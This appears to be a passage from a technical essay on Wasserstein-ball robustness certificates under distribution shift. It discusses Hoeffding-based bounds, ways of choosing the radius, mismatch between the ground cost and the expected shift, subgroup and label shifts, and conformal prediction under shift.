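If we choose the λ that gives the lowest bound on the same sample, λ is no longer independent of that sample. One remedy is to choose λ on other data. With 1,000 data points, using 100 to choose λ and 900 to compute the bound raises the added term only to 0.041. Another remedy is to list k candidates in advance and replace log(1/α) with log(k/α). With 100 candidates and all 1,000 data points, the term is 0.062.

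*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* also relies on Hoeffding's inequality. Its Lemma 1 states that the certificate is within τ of its true expectation, with probability 1 − α, once n is at least log(2/α)/(2τ²). For 1,000 people and 95% confidence, τ is 0.043, slightly more than 0.039 because the lemma limits errors in both directions. But the distances rᵢ come from one optimization over the same sample with a shared budget, so each person's term depends on everyone else's data, and Hoeffding's inequality for independent terms does not apply. Optimizing on the sample also biases the result downward, because the λ that looks best there partly reflects chance. Choosing λ using data from people outside the sample removes both problems.

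### Taking the radius from past shifts

Someone has to decide how large a shift to expect in the distribution met in use. Wicker and colleagues say that in practice one would use domain knowledge. They use the upper quartile of the distances between US states, which assumes that the next shift will resemble a move between two states on their list.

The training data came from California, so the most relevant distances are those from California to other states. Only 49 of the 1,225 pairs of states include California. If a new place were exchangeable with those 49 states, meaning it was as likely as any of them to be the furthest from California, the probability that its distance exceeded the largest of theirs would be at most 1/50. Another country, or a year with a new insurance law, may not be exchangeable with them. Past years differed less than states did, so a radius based on those years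 could also have been too small for a move across a state border.

Guo turns this reasoning into a procedure by using split-conformal calibration to set the radius from earlier cases. The resulting coverage holds on average over exchangeable cases, not separately for each one. In experiments on inventory and portfolio problems, calibration could make the guarantees more reliable, but it did not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) sets a separate radius for each historical data source and study arm, and it too has to assume that each source lies within its radius.

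Measured distances also contain sampling error. Even two samples from the same state differ, and for order 1 the expected distance between samples is at least the distance between the distributions they came from. The error therefore tends to make the radius too large, which is safe but loosens the certificate. Splitting one state's data at random and measuring the distance between the halves would show how much of a measured distance between states could be noise.

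Unlabeled new inputs can show that a radius is too small. For any function whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the difference between its averages under two distributions is at most their order-1 Wasserstein distance. If distance between images is Euclidean, the distance between the two mean images is also at most the order-1 distance. So if the mean of the new images is 0.5 from the mean of the old ones, and sampling error is small, the new distribution lies outside a ball of radius 0.141 around the old one. Equal means do not prove that it lies inside.

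### Whether the distance fits the shift

A radius is meaningful only if the ground cost assigns small distances to the expected shifts. Suppose a camera setting adds 0.02 to every pixel value. If distance is the largest change to any value, the shift is 0.02. In Euclidean distance, it is 0.02 · √784 = 0.56 for a digit image and 0.02 · √3,072 = 1.11 for a CIFAR-10 image. No coupling gives a smaller distance, because the mean image moves just as far. A Euclidean radius of 0.141 on CIFAR-10 therefore covers a uniform brightness change of only 0.0025, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Most people would hardly notice a brightness change of 0.02, but on CIFAR-10 its Euclidean distance is larger than that of turning one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1, which is 1. For brightness, a cost on the parameters of the transformation, like the one Kumar and colleagues use, fits much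 better.

A different problem is that a certificate can cover a shift even if the model fails on an entire new subgroup. Suppose 1% of a clinic's scans start to come from a new type of scanner and lie at distance 10 from all earlier scans. The order-1 distance is 0.1, so a certificate with ρ = 0.1 covers the shift. But if the certified error rate is 5%, the model may still fail on every scan from the new scanner, since these are only 1% of the data. Once the clinic has replaced all its scanners, the order-1 distance is 10 and the certificate no longer applies.

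A Wasserstein ball is an inefficient tool when a subgroup is already in the data and only its share changes. Suppose two groups are a distance of 10 apart and the smaller one grows from 10% to 30% of the population. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between the old and new populations is 2, which is probably too large for a useful certificate. But if the model's error rate is 20% in the smaller group and 5% in the larger, we can calculate by reweighting that the overall rate rises from 6.5% to 9.5%.

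Changed labels are the hardest case. Le and Malick allow a finite label cost κ, added to the distance between inputs, whereas an infinite cost rules out any change in class proportions. Suppose all healthy scans are at one point and all diseased scans are at another, a distance D away, and a perfect classifier puts its boundary halfway between them. If the share of diseased patients rises from 10% to 20%, a tenth of the weight must change both scan and label, so the order-1 distance is 0.1(κ + D). The classifier still makes no errors, but an adversary with the same budget can also relabel scans at cost κ each or move them to the boundary at cost D/2 each. For any κ, one of these options produces an error rate of at least 30%, with the minimum at κ = D/2. A certificate that covers this harmless shift would therefore have to allow for an error rate of at least 30%.

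Separate certificates for each class avoid this. If the certificates bound the error rate at 4% for diseased patients and 2% for healthy ones, the error rate is at most 4% for any mixture of the two, as long as the distribution of scans in each class stays within that class's ball.

The unchanged label rule in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* differs from an infinite label cost. The unchanged rule allows class proportions to change, and an input that crosses the true class boundary gets a new label. With an infinite label cost, that input would keep its old label. Neither condition covers a change in the labeling rule itself, such as a new medical definition that gives the same scan a different diagnosis.

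### Measuring the shift in scores instead of inputs

Few studies other than the comparison between US states have compared a neural network's certified ball with measured shifts. Two studies from 2025 instead use conformal prediction to connect Wasserstein distances to observed shifts. This method outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores each candidate label and includes those with scores below a threshold set on calibration data.

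*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) measures the order-1 distance W between the distributions of these scores before and after the shift. If the density of the calibration scores never exceeds K, the probability of including the true label changes by at most √(2KW). This holds because W equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. Where the curves differ by Δ, the calibration curve can close the gap with a slope of at most K, so W is at least Δ²/(2K). With K = 1 and W = 0.005, the promised 90% may fall to 80%.

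Scores are single numbers, so they avoid the dimension problem, and the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from shrinks like 1/√n. But we can measure how far the scores have shifted only after the shift has happened, so this measurement cannot replace a radius chosen in advance.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new distribution. Its tests include ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs. A bound based on weighted cumulative curves is provably tighter than the order-1 Wasserstein bound and gave better results on most image data sets, though not on ImageNet-C at severity level 1. The Wasserstein bound did better on regression tasks, possibly because the tighter bound is harder to optimize.
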